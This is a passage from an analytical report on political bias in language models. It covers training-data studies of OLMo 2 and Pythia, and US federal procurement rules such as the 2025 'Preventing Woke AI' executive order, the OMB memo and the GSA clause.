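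That leaves at least two possibilities. GPT-3.5 may have written the left-leaning statements in a way that sounded more like established fact. Or the models may already have associated reliable-sounding text with left-leaning text during pretraining, so that rewarding one also rewarded the other. The Pythia models were small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and are now very old. The result is therefore better evidence that such an association can arise than that current models have it.

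Later work on training data makes the association more plausible. *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues, 2025) examined OLMo 2, whose developers have published all of its training data. A language model classified documents in large samples of that data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
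|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Later pretraining on selected sources | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Post-training on example answers | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Post-training on preferences | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

The two sides' documents also came from different types of source. In the later pretraining data, highly ranked news outlets supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents and 1% of the right-leaning ones, while blogs supplied 7% and 21% respectively. A model that learns to rate news reports as more reliable than blogs could pick up an unintended political lean. To test this, researchers could pretrain a model on equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text from each type of source, then repeat the truth training and check whether the lean still appeared.

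Across eight policy issues, the side that dominated the training data closely matched the side the models took (r = 0.90). Eight issues is a small sample, and the researchers didn't retrain a model on different data, so the result doesn't show that the data caused the models' stances. The counts of left- and right-leaning documents are also sensitive to classifier errors. On hand-labelled news articles, the classifier scored 71 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Most documents were neutral, so wrongly labelling about 3% of the neutral ones in the main pretraining sample as left-leaning would account for the sample's entire surplus of left-leaning documents. That many errors in one direction seem unlikely for pages about cooking or football, but the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain.

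If training data is a major cause, a model can lean left even if its developer is unbiased, and neutral post-training may hide the lean without removing it. Tam argued that this happened in Llama 3.1, though her evidence for a hidden partisan structure was weak. A model intended to be conservative can also inherit the lean. The Post found that Arya, which the social media company Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

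### What the US government asks for

The US government now addresses political bias in language models through its purchasing contracts. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, is an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, and it doesn't regulate models that companies sell to anyone else.

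The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to fix noncompliance within a reasonable time, the vendor pays for removing the model.

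The truth-seeking principle covers both slanted factual beliefs and trained suppression of facts, as seen in Chinese models. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty depends on the state of the evidence, so political disagreement alone wouldn't justify telling a user that the cause of global warming is unknown. The neutrality principle is harder to apply. It calls for neutral tools, which suggests a test of outputs, but its prohibition on developers concerns intent. A model that picked up a political lean from news articles would fail the test of outputs, but its developer would not clearly have violated the prohibition. The exception for prompted judgments permits a persuasive essay on request, but the order doesn't address a model that adjusts its answers to stored information about a user without telling them.

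The two principles can also conflict. The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, in which it includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, but also concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. Those concepts carry values, but people also use them to make some claims that evidence can test, such as that a bank rejects black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances. A vendor that trained its model to avoid the subject would sacrifice accuracy to appear neutral, which is the fault the order says it wants to prevent.

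On December 11, 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued agencies a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It directs vendors to measure and disclose political bias (Washington Examiner, *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*). The memo took effect in March 2026 and expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise (Digital Policy Alert). The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, followed with contract language dated October 19, 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Technology companies had objected to the draft, partly over its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Later in October, the Pentagon sent its own guidance to procurement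 officials (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Hickok (2026) criticises the OMB memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. This matters because existing tests can give very different results. OpenAI could cite its estimate that fewer than one ChatGPT response in 10,000 shows political bias, and a critic could cite the Post's finding that 80% of answers from an OpenAI model were entirely left-leaning. Both figures can be accurate because OpenAI's covers all traffic and the Post's covers 30-word answers to divisive questions. An agency that wants a meaningful disclosure would first have to specify the claim being tested. It would then have to require matched requests to test for unequal treatment, varied askers to test for adaptation, issue-by-issue results to identify a default side, and error rates on facts that are awkward for each party.
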